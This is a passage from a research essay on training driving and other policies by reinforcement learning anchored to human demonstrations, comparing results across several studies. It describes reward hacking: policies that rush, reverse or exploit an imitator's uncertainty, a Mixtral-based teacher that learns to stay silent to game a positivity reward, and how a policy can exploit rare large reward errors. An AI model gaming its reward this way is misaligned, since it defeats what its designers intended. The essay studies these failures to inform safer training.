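Thirty minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. The margins of error are 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, so the at-fault rates for 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours are indistinguishable. More data may still have helped a little, since the score kept improving and total collisions kept falling.

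Ten minutes of human data was too little, because although at-fault collisions fell, total collisions rose and the score dropped. At every amount of data tested, the anchored policies left the road about twice as often as the reward-only policy.

Collisions the policy did not cause (the total minus at-fault collisions) occurred in 0.6% of scenes without human data, 2.5% with the 10-minute anchor and 1.3% with the 30-minute one. Anchored cars drive more slowly, and real drivers behind them would probably have braked in time to avoid some of these crashes.

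The 30 minutes covers only the demonstrations. Self-play also used roads, starting positions and goals from 50,000 recorded scenes of nine seconds each, which add up to 125 hours of traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues varied the number of scenes to see how much it mattered. The next table gives at-fault collisions in human replay on 200 difficult new scenes, chosen because the recorded car's path crossed many others.

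| Scenes used for self-play | No human driving | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.8% |

Half an hour of human driving helped at every training-set size, and three hours never helped more. But the number of scenes made a much larger difference. Going from 10 to 10,000 cut at-fault collisions by more than 90%, with or without demonstrations. Human data can't make up for training on few scenes, at least in these amounts.

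In the 2024 study, the reward-only policy hit another vehicle in 27.3% of cases, while its successor in the 2026 study did so in 2.7% of scenes. The experiments differ in simulator, choice of test car and crash penalty, but the extra scenes and training steps probably explain much of the improvement.

### Pace, path and the force of a crash

Cornelisse and colleagues also measured each car's distance from the recorded driver's position. They split this distance into an error along the path, which shows a difference in pace, and an error across it, which shows a different lane or line.

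| Policy | Error along the path | Error across the path |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 13.3 metres | 2.4 metres |
| Anchored | 5.6 metres | 1.3 metres |

Most of the reward-only policy's error came from haste, and the penalty more than halved that error. The anchored policies probably still reach their goals sooner than human drivers do. Their drives averaged 64 steps, while the human recordings usually last about 90, and each car's goal is its last recorded position. The comparison is rough because a driver who spends the last seconds of a recording waiting at a red light has reached the goal early.

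The anchored policies' crashes were also less severe. The researchers measured severity by the change in the car's velocity on impact, because the risk of serious injury rises substantially when that change exceeds 15 miles per hour. They report that 23.3% of the reward-only policy's at-fault collisions exceeded that threshold, compared with 2.0% of the anchored policy's.

The paper lists 213 at-fault collisions for the reward-only policy and 62 for the anchored one, but no whole number of crashes out of 62 gives the anchored policy's 2.0% share of severe crashes. The percentages may cover only some of the collisions, since they would fit one severe crash out of 51 for the anchored policy and 20 out of 86 for the reward-only policy. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but a rate based on a single crash is very uncertain. The paper's average impact of 2.10 metres per second for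 the reward-only policy also can't describe the same crashes as the percentages, which imply an average of at least 2.5.

### Realism scores

Most of these studies also test whether the driving looks human, and two use the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark in which a model simulates each scene 32 times. For features such as speed and distance to the nearest object, the scoring program estimates how probable the recorded human value was, given the 32 simulations, then takes the geometric mean over the time steps. If the human's speed had a probability of 0.9 for half of the steps and 0.1 for the other half, the speed score would be √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. The overall score combines all the features.

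The usual baselines on this benchmark learn by imitation alone. SMART predicts every road user's next short movement from the map and everyone's movements so far, much as a language model predicts the next word. CAT-K trains such a model further by having it run its own simulations and learn to stay close to the recordings.

*SPACeR* trains a policy by self-play, using a SMART model trained with CAT-K as the anchor. The anchor learned from about 500,000 scenes, while the policy trained for a billion steps on 10,000. The policy receives only what lies within 50 metres, while the anchor receives information about the whole scene. Training penalises the policy for diverging from the anchor, measured as KL(policy ‖ anchor), and an optional reward adds the anchor's log-probability for each action taken.

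| Study | Policy | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse and colleagues | Reward only | 0.680 |
| | Anchor from 30 minutes of driving | 0.725 |
| | SMART with CAT-K, imitation only | 0.755 |
| *SPACeR* | Reward only | 0.710 |
| | Simple cloned anchor, full dataset | 0.716 |
| | SMART anchor with CAT-K | 0.741 |
| | SMART with CAT-K, imitation only | 0.766 |

The studies used different set-ups, so scores are best compared within each study. GIGAFLOW's score of 0.62 apparently came from another version of the benchmark, since human recordings scored only 0.72 there.

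In the 2026 experiment, fitting the anchor to more than 30 minutes of driving did not raise the realism score further. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that anchor quality limits the score. *SPACeR* offers mixed evidence. Its strong anchor worked better than a simple clone, but a policy trained with a much smaller SMART model as its anchor still scored 0.732, even though that model scored only 0.636.

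The two studies disagree about how much simple cloned anchors improve realism. An anchor fitted to 30 minutes of driving raised it by 0.045 in the 2026 experiment, while one fitted to the full dataset raised it by only 0.006 in *SPACeR*. The amount of data can't explain the difference. A likelier reason is the penalty's weight, which was 0.075 in the 2026 experiment but 0.01 for the simple clone in *SPACeR*, where larger values made training unstable. The number of training steps and the available actions also differed.

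*SPACeR* also tested which parts of its method mattered. With only the task reward, the policy scored 0.70. Adding the log-probability reward gave 0.69, while adding the KL penalty instead gave 0.73. By the algebra above, the KL penalty also rewards variety. Without that reward for variety, the policy tends to choose the most common human action every time, whereas real drivers vary.

With the penalty in place, the policy no longer needed a reward for reaching its goal, and removing that reward raised realism slightly, to 0.74. Human drivers are usually heading to a destination, so the anchor can keep the policy moving forward without making it rush.

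The method also worked for pedestrians and cyclists. Their realism score was 0.648 for reward alone, 0.668 for the simple cloned anchor, and 0.729 for this method.

The score measures resemblance to particular recordings, including their mistakes, so a higher score doesn't always mean better behaviour. In one scene described in *SPACeR*, the recorded driver turned into a car park, but the simulated car drove straight on. It did so legally and without touching the kerb, yet received a low score for its use of the map. In another, sensor errors made two recorded cars appear to collide, so the benchmark penalised simulations in which they passed safely.

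### Why not imitate and leave out the reward?

If the aim is human behaviour, imitation alone seems the obvious method, and it does produce the highest realism scores. Its weakness is safety, especially when data is scarce. Cornelisse and colleagues compared SMART with their anchored policies in human replay:

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions, SMART | At-fault collisions, anchored self-play |
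|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 25.0% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 52 days | 1.6% | not tested |

SMART improved steadily with more data, but even with the full dataset it had more than twice as many at-fault collisions as a policy anchored to 30 minutes of human data. The full dataset's 52 days count only the car that made each recording. The full model also learned from the surrounding traffic, which Cornelisse and colleagues estimate at up to seven months of driving in total.

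The advantage in at-fault collisions is smaller on the 200 difficult scenes, where the full SMART model caused collisions in 2.7% of runs and the policies anchored to 30 minutes or more of human data caused them in 2.1% to 2.8%. The policies roughly keep their lead in score, at 0.93 or more against 0.43, but not in at-fault collisions, although Cornelisse and colleagues write that the margins over SMART stay the same on these scenes. The score is also a harsh test for SMART, which doesn't seem to receive the destination as an input.

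Their self-play comparison with SMART is harder to trust. When SMART controlled every car, more than half of them left the road, regardless of how much data it was trained on. *SPACeR* reports 9% to 13% for the same kind of model, so the two simulators may use different criteria for leaving the road.

Several years earlier, Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo had tested a more balanced mixture of imitation and reward in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their reward penalised a car for coming within about a metre of another road user or the road's edge, and the car learned everything else from an imitation loss on the recorded situations. The table counts a collision or leaving the road as a failure.

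| Training | Failures on the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures on all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combination of imitation and reward had 38% fewer failures than the best imitator. Across all scenes, the imitator did slightly better and covered more of the route. Adding a reward was therefore most useful in dangerous situations, which are rare in recordings of good drivers. In later work at Waymo, Peng, Luo and colleagues also reduced an imitation model's collisions on the Sim Agents benchmark by training it further with reinforcement learning (*Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine Tuning for Autonomous Driving*).

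The reward-only policy in the 2022 experiment was slow, unlike the hasty policies described so far. It received no reward for making progress, and in one example it slowed down in a junction until another car hit it from behind. It still swerved, accelerated abruptly and used the extreme control settings more than people do. With the imitation loss added, its distribution of actions was much like that of the human drivers.

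Lu and colleagues categorized 40 failures of the combined method and 40 of the adversarial imitator. Seven of the combined method's failures involved entering the wrong lane or merging badly, compared with none of the imitator's. The reward had no term for lanes, and the imitation loss was apparently too weak in those situations to compensate.

### Drivers who react, and people who judge

In human replay, other road users don't react to the car being tested, which probably favours anchored policies. The recorded traffic left room for a human driver at a particular moment. A car that follows her path at her pace will find the same gaps open, but a car that arrives three seconds early may find another vehicle there. Real drivers might have adjusted to either car. Of the 40 failures of the combined method that Lu and colleagues examined, 15 happened because the car had departed from the recording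 and a replayed road user then ran into it.

A policy can also do well in human replay by learning to drive among traffic that never reacts. Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies directly against the recordings. These policies caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of human-replay scenes, fewer than any of the self-play policies, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes when they drove among copies of themselves.

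The researchers therefore ran another test on the 200 difficult scenes. In this test, the other vehicles kept to the middle of their lane and used the Intelligent Driver Model to react to the vehicle in front.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions, recorded traffic | At-fault collisions, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 10 minutes | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
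| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

The anchored policies still did better than the one without human data, but by less, and the 3-hour policy was hardly better at all. With margins of error of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, only the 30-hour policy shows a clear advantage in reacting traffic. This suggests that human replay exaggerates the benefit of a small amount of data, but the formula only roughly approximates a human driver, so the policies may perform differently among real drivers.

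*SPACeR* proposes testing other driving programs in traffic that its own policies control and that reacts to the program being tested. The programs' scores in this traffic correlated less with their scores in replayed human traffic than their scores in CAT-K-controlled traffic did. *SPACeR* takes the lower correlation as a sign of greater realism, but odd behaviour by the traffic could also cause it.

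None of these studies counts how often a car reversed to its goal or drove in the oncoming lane for no reason. The errors along and across the path depend only on the car's position, so a car that reversed along the human path at the right speed would have an error of zero. The experiments show that anchored policies are less hasty and stay closer to human paths, but we can only infer that the penalty prevents the most conspicuous kinds of improper driving.

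These studies also did not ask independent judges whether the driving looked human. Cornelisse and Vinitsky watched 50 scenes and concluded that the anchored cars kept more distance and fitted in better with the recorded drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues similarly report that their anchored cars left larger gaps, yielded at junctions and did not cut in. Both teams judged their own policies, and neither reports hiding which policy was which.

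The Diplomacy tournament was a stronger test of this kind, because people played alongside the agents without knowing which player was the machine. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest a similar test for driving, in which people would drive in virtual reality, but say that only driving on real roads can truly show whether a policy is compatible with human drivers.

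## When do demonstrations fail to help, or do harm?

A policy that copies people also copies their mistakes, errors in the recordings, and the anchor's extrapolations to situations nobody recorded. Human data can do particular harm where people are bad at the task, or where a better way of doing it looks strange.

### Drivers in a skid

*Oversteer* happens when a car's rear tyres lose their grip and the car turns further than the driver intended. To recover, the driver has to steer against the skid and work the pedals correctly at the same time, which most drivers can't do. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (Lee and Kong, 2025) used this situation to train policies on poor demonstrations. In the simulator, a plate in a slippery road kicks the rear of the car sideways. The car then has to straighten out and avoid up to two obstacles 30 to 70 metres ahead.

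A person drove 200 of these runs with a racing wheel, which gave 21 minutes of recordings. Lee and Kong then trained policies in five ways and tested each in 500 runs. The human driver's figure comes from 100 runs.

| Driver or training method | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Human driver | about 15% |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.4% |
| Reward plus a learned reward for resembling the recordings | 8.6% |
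| Reward only | 19.0% |
| Reward plus an imitation loss | 34.6% |
| Reward plus a filtered imitation loss (their method) | 81.8% |

The poor recordings helped when used as an imitation loss but did harm when used as a learned reward. Lee and Kong say the learned reward distorted the real one. It may have done harm because it applies wherever the policy goes, whereas the imitation loss applies only in the recorded situations. An anchor penalty also applies everywhere, but Lee and Kong did not test one.

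Even the imitation loss held the policy back. Suppose the critic values the driver's action at 2 and a better action at 5. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from the driver's action to the better one raises the expected return by 0.3, so the reward pushes the policy that way, and the imitation loss pushes it back. Lee and Kong therefore gave each recorded action a weight of

w = max(0, Q(human action) − Q(policy's action))

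where Q is the critic's estimate of the return. If the human's action has an estimate of 5 and the policy's has 3, the weight is 2. If the policy's has 6, the weight is zero and the policy ignores that recording. In 87 of this method's 91 failures, obstacles blocked the direction in which the car was sliding, so 81.8% is close to the best possible result.

The filter works well for learning a skill, but it would remove much of the protection against improper behaviour. In the earlier example of a goal behind the car, reversing earns more than turning round, so if the policy already reverses, a recording of a person turning round gets a weight of zero. The weight is also zero where two ways of driving earn the same reward, so the policy can't learn from the recordings which side to pass a stopped van on. Lee and Kong also add the policy's own attempts to the demonstrations whenever they earn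 more than the average demonstration, so after enough training the demonstrations may be mostly the policy's own driving.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky got a more encouraging result with flawed data. When they replayed their recorded human actions, cars left the road in more than 12% of cases, but their anchored policy left the road in only 2% to 4%. They conclude that reinforcement learning can make up for some of the anchor's weaknesses.

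When each policy drove every car in the 200 training scenes, the anchored policy left the road in 3.5% of cases and the reward-only policy in 3.1%. The anchored policy also left the road more often on unseen scenes with recorded traffic. It seems that the reward taught the policy to stay on the road and the anchor made this slightly harder.

In ordinary driving, the reward could correct bad examples because even a half-trained policy often succeeds and can learn which actions work. In a skid, one wrong action usually ruins the run, so a policy has few successes from which to learn better actions than the driver's mistaken ones.

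### Errors from the recording

The drivers in those recordings can't really have left the road 12% of the time. Cornelisse and Vinitsky had to calculate the drivers' actions from the cars' recorded movements, so small errors in the recorded positions can become wrong actions.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky measured how much the quality of a recording matters. Waymo's cars record their own movements accurately and those of surrounding cars less accurately. The researchers cloned one policy from the recording cars and another from randomly chosen cars in the same traffic, then tested both in control of the recording car. The policy cloned from the recording cars reached its goal in 73% of tests and left the road in 11%, while the other reached its goal in 48% and left the road in 18%. The other drivers may also have driven differently, but noise in the recordings is the likelier cause of such a large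 gap. They therefore used only the recording cars for their anchor.

Errors in the data can also make a policy look worse than it is. When the same researchers reviewed the anchored policy's failures in a sample of 200 scenes, they attributed about 35% to problems such as goals that no car could reach.

The device people use to drive can affect their driving style. Gao and colleagues asked three non-expert players to drive in the racing game TORCS for three hours each with the four arrow keys. The game recorded their steering (left, right or neither) and pedal use (accelerate, brake or neither) five times a second. Players can't hold the wheel slightly to one side with a key, so these recordings contain only bang-bang and bang-off-bang control.

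Suppose a bend needs steady steering at 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1. A player using arrow keys taps left for one step in five, and an anchor fitted to her recordings gives full left a probability of 20% and straight ahead nearly 80%. If the anchor gives 0.2 a probability of only one in a thousand, and the penalty is λ times the KL divergence with the trained policy as the first argument, a policy that always steers at 0.2 incurs a penalty of 6.9λ at every step. A policy that taps like the player incurs almost none. The penalty would encourage the switching that engineers want to remove.

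This is an inference from how the data was recorded. Gao and colleagues did not measure smoothness, and their policies could not have steered smoothly because they were limited to the same nine key combinations as the players. On this data, a method with an imitation loss did better at first, but their own method, which has no such loss, later did better. They suggest that imitating imperfect players caused this.

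Better equipment avoids the problem, and Lee and Kong's driver used a steering wheel. But to get smooth steering, Lee and Kong used a physical limit, which is easier to rely on than a recorded demonstration. When a policy chose the steering angle directly, it turned the wheel at up to 18,000 degrees per second, fast enough to go from one end of its range to the other in a twentieth of a second. They made the policy choose how fast to turn the wheel instead, with a maximum of 700 degrees per second.

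### Guesses that a policy can exploit

An anchor that is overconfident in situations missing from its data will penalise sensible actions there. But an appropriately uncertain anchor gives some probability to actions that no human would take, so a policy can choose those actions with little penalty.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) begins with a weakness of the KL divergence, which is that a policy can stay close to a good imitator of a person without staying close to the person. Suppose a driver never turns across oncoming traffic without looking, but an imitator of her does so 1% of the time, as does a policy trained to stay close to the imitator. The policy's divergence from the imitator is 0, and the driver's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01. But the policy's divergence from the driver is infinite, because the policy sometimes does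 what she never does.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program that might describe the person's behaviour. It gives shorter programs more weight, rules out those that don't fit the recordings, and averages the predictions of the rest. The proof has four steps:

1. Choose an event that has never happened in the recordings, such as the first time a car meets a flooded tunnel.
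2. For every program that describes the person, there is a twin that behaves identically until the event and then does whatever earns the most reward. The twin needs some extra code, of length Δ bits.
3. The imitator gives the twin at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The recordings can't change this ratio, because the two programs have made identical predictions so far.
4. After the event, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least roughly 2^(−Δ). A policy that behaves this way has a total divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ in the units used so far.

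The limit applies to the total divergence over all future steps. If the extra code takes 200 bits, that total is at most about 139 nats, which averages 0.00014 nats per step over a million steps. A penalty strict enough to prevent this would leave almost no room for any other departure from human behaviour.

Adding more recordings barely helps. As more simple events appear in the recordings, the simplest event that hasn't yet appeared takes a little more code to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this code grows extraordinarily slowly. They point out that developers of self-driving cars still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

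The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that no computer can run, and a policy capable enough to find the behaviour that earns the most reward. The harm also depends on that behaviour being bad, which is a claim about the reward that the proof does not cover. The theorem puts the trained policy first in the divergence, whereas both driving studies by Cornelisse put the anchor first. With the anchor first, a policy that dropped all ordinary behaviour after the event would incur a large penalty, so the theorem does not apply directly to those studies.

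Cohen and colleagues also had Mixtral, a language model, write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained a copy of the model to play the teacher, rewarding it when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited the copy's total divergence from the anchor, the original Mixtral, to 10 per conversation in some training runs and 20 in others.

The trained teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and the student tends to go silent when the teacher does. Falling silent used up most of the permitted divergence from Mixtral at the start. Once the conversation had gone quiet, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. In longer conversations with the same total limit on divergence, the share of empty replies stayed the same or rose.

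A policy that always does something the anchor does once in 22,000 conversations has a total divergence of 10 from the anchor. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even one of 22,000 real conversations, so the trained policy had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the anchor. An automatic judge preferred the original teacher to the one trained with a divergence limit of 10 in 85% of comparisons, and to the one trained with a limit of 20 in 89%.

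These results come from three training runs at each limit, after the researchers discarded a fourth run that had learned poorly. They support the claim that a policy can steer an anchor into a simple pattern and stay there with little penalty. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't test the theorem itself.

### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is to use the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives to an action, instead of the average. Suppose five models remain plausible when a car meets something new:

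| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Models 3 to 5 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.976 | 0.90 |
| Swerve | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.024 | 0 |

A policy that always swerves incurs a penalty of only 3.7λ when the average is the anchor, but an infinite penalty when the lowest probabilities are used instead. The lowest probabilities add up to 0.90, and with the remaining probability of 0.10 the imitator asks a person what to do.

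The proposal of Cohen and colleagues is nearly the reverse of what Huang and colleagues did when they combined five driving networks into one wider anchor. The wider anchor gives the policy more freedom where the networks disagree, which helps if the policy chooses well there. Cohen and colleagues would give it less freedom in such cases, which is safer if the reward is wrong.

If one of the plausible models describes the person exactly, the new penalty is at least as strict as a penalty for departing from what the person would do. Requests for help also become rarer, since the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over all time. That still allows many requests, and a driver can't answer one during a skid. For example, if the probability at step t were 1 divided by the square root of t, that sum would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps,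 which is about 28 hours of driving at ten steps a second.

Nobody has yet tested the idea on a real system, because computing such an imitator exactly is impractical. Cohen and colleagues think a group of networks might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

### Rewards with rare but enormous errors

The second theoretical objection to the penalty concerns the reward and applies even if the anchor is perfect. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the sum of the true value and an error. They ask how much reward a policy can gain from errors alone while staying close to the anchor, as measured by the divergence with the trained policy as its first argument.

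The answer depends on how rare large errors are. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the anchor's errors are heavy-tailed and exceed t points with probability 1/t³. A policy could make such errors with probability 10/t instead and otherwise behave like the anchor. It would gain at least about 10 points of reward and no true value. The last column shows the same change when the anchor's errors are light-tailed and exceed t points with probability e^(−t).

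| Size of error, t | How often the policy makes it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can make the divergence arbitrarily small by choosing rarer and larger errors, whereas with this light tail, gaining 10 points from errors requires a divergence of at least about 7.6. A chi-squared penalty of the kind that Laidlaw and colleagues use would stop the policy in the heavy-tailed case, because its chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 in the top row to a billion in the bottom one.

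Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two networks that rate the output of language models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. If 1% of a model's outputs were the highest-scoring text they found, the divergence would be about 13 and the average score would rise by less than 0.03. The search could not cover all possible text, but it found no sign that the problem affects these two networks.

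Light-tailed reward error is not enough for safety. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty can raise the true value without limit when the error is light-tailed, but only if the error is independent of the true value and the true value has no upper bound. They say real rewards seem to violate the independence assumption. For example, the errors in a driving reward that omits comfort are largest on the roughest drives.

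A reward with fixed upper and lower limits prevents this failure. Cornelisse and colleagues give a car at most +1 for arriving and −1 for a crash, so the theorem doesn't undermine their method. But small errors can still lead to improper behaviour, as in the earlier example, where the gain from reversing was only 0.264. Limits can also do harm where extreme outcomes matter. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading program with capped rewards would have no more reason to avoid a huge loss than a moderate one.

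### Strange actions that are better

A penalty on unusual actions also discourages those that people would welcome if they understood them. The best-known example is the 37th move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016. The move looked so odd that commentators first took it for a mistake, and AlphaGo estimated that a human would play it about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo won the game, and many players came to admire the move.

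An anchor penalty could have prevented it. The arithmetic is the same as in Diplomacy. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a move that people play once in 10,000 times would have to raise the chance of winning by 85 percentage points to become as likely as a move they play half the time. With a weight of 0.001, less than one percentage point would be enough.

AlphaGo's search favoured moves that were likely under a network trained to imitate human players, but this preference weakened the more often the search examined a move. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee Sedol.

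Go has a complete reward because players want to win and the rules define winning exactly. A strange move that wins more often is therefore a better move.

A reward for arriving covers only part of what people want from a car. A strange manoeuvre that gets the car to its goal five seconds earlier may be a real improvement, or it may save time by frightening a cyclist. The reward is the same in both cases, and so is the penalty for departing from human demonstrations if people make both manoeuvres equally rarely. A designer with an incomplete reward therefore has a good reason to accept losing some improvements.

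Human data can still be necessary when the reward is complete. StarCraft also has a clear winner, but AlphaStar was far weaker without human games because it rarely discovered good strategies by itself. In driving, human data has to define part of the goal as well as help the search for a good policy.

Imitation can make a policy less successful when the reward already covers most of what matters. A driver in a skid mainly wants to avoid spinning or hitting anything, and in the skid experiment, a policy that ignored the driver's worse actions succeeded more than five times as often as she did. Making that policy drive like her would have lost most of this improvement.

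### Relaxing the human standard

Designers can let the penalty fade during training, as Rajeswaran and colleagues did with their robot hand. This works well when the reward is complete, because the policy starts well and can later outperform the demonstrators. When the reward is incomplete, fading the penalty lets the improper behaviour return. In the one-step reversing example, a modest cut in the penalty's weight made reversing, which had been rare, the usual choice.

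Filtering the demonstrations is safer if the filter doesn't depend on the reward alone. A designer can discard recordings with faulty sensors, impossible movements or obvious mistakes, and keep those in which people drove slowly or took a longer route. This takes more work than Lee and Kong's formula, because someone has to decide which lower-scoring behaviour is a mistake and which is proper.

Operators can also correct the policy as it learns. In DAgger, a method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, the learner acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation it reached, and the learner trains on these examples along with the earlier ones. An anchor built this way would cover situations that the policy reaches but the original demonstrations missed, such as the edge of the road. The method works only if the expert knows the right action. The driver in the skid experiment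 failed about 85% of the time, so her corrections would often have been wrong too.

Another option is to keep the penalty and review strange actions one at a time. The anchor can help find them, since an action with a low human probability and a high estimated return is either an improvement or an exploit. At ten decisions a second, a car makes 36,000 an hour, so if one in a thousand were strange enough to flag, reviewers would have 36 cases for every hour of driving. They could manage that when testing a finished policy, but not over 20 billion steps of training. They would also need to see what happened after each action, because an expert may at first reject a good one, as the commentators did with move 37. If the reviewers approve an action, the designer can add it to the demonstrations and refit the anchor so the penalty no longer discourages it.
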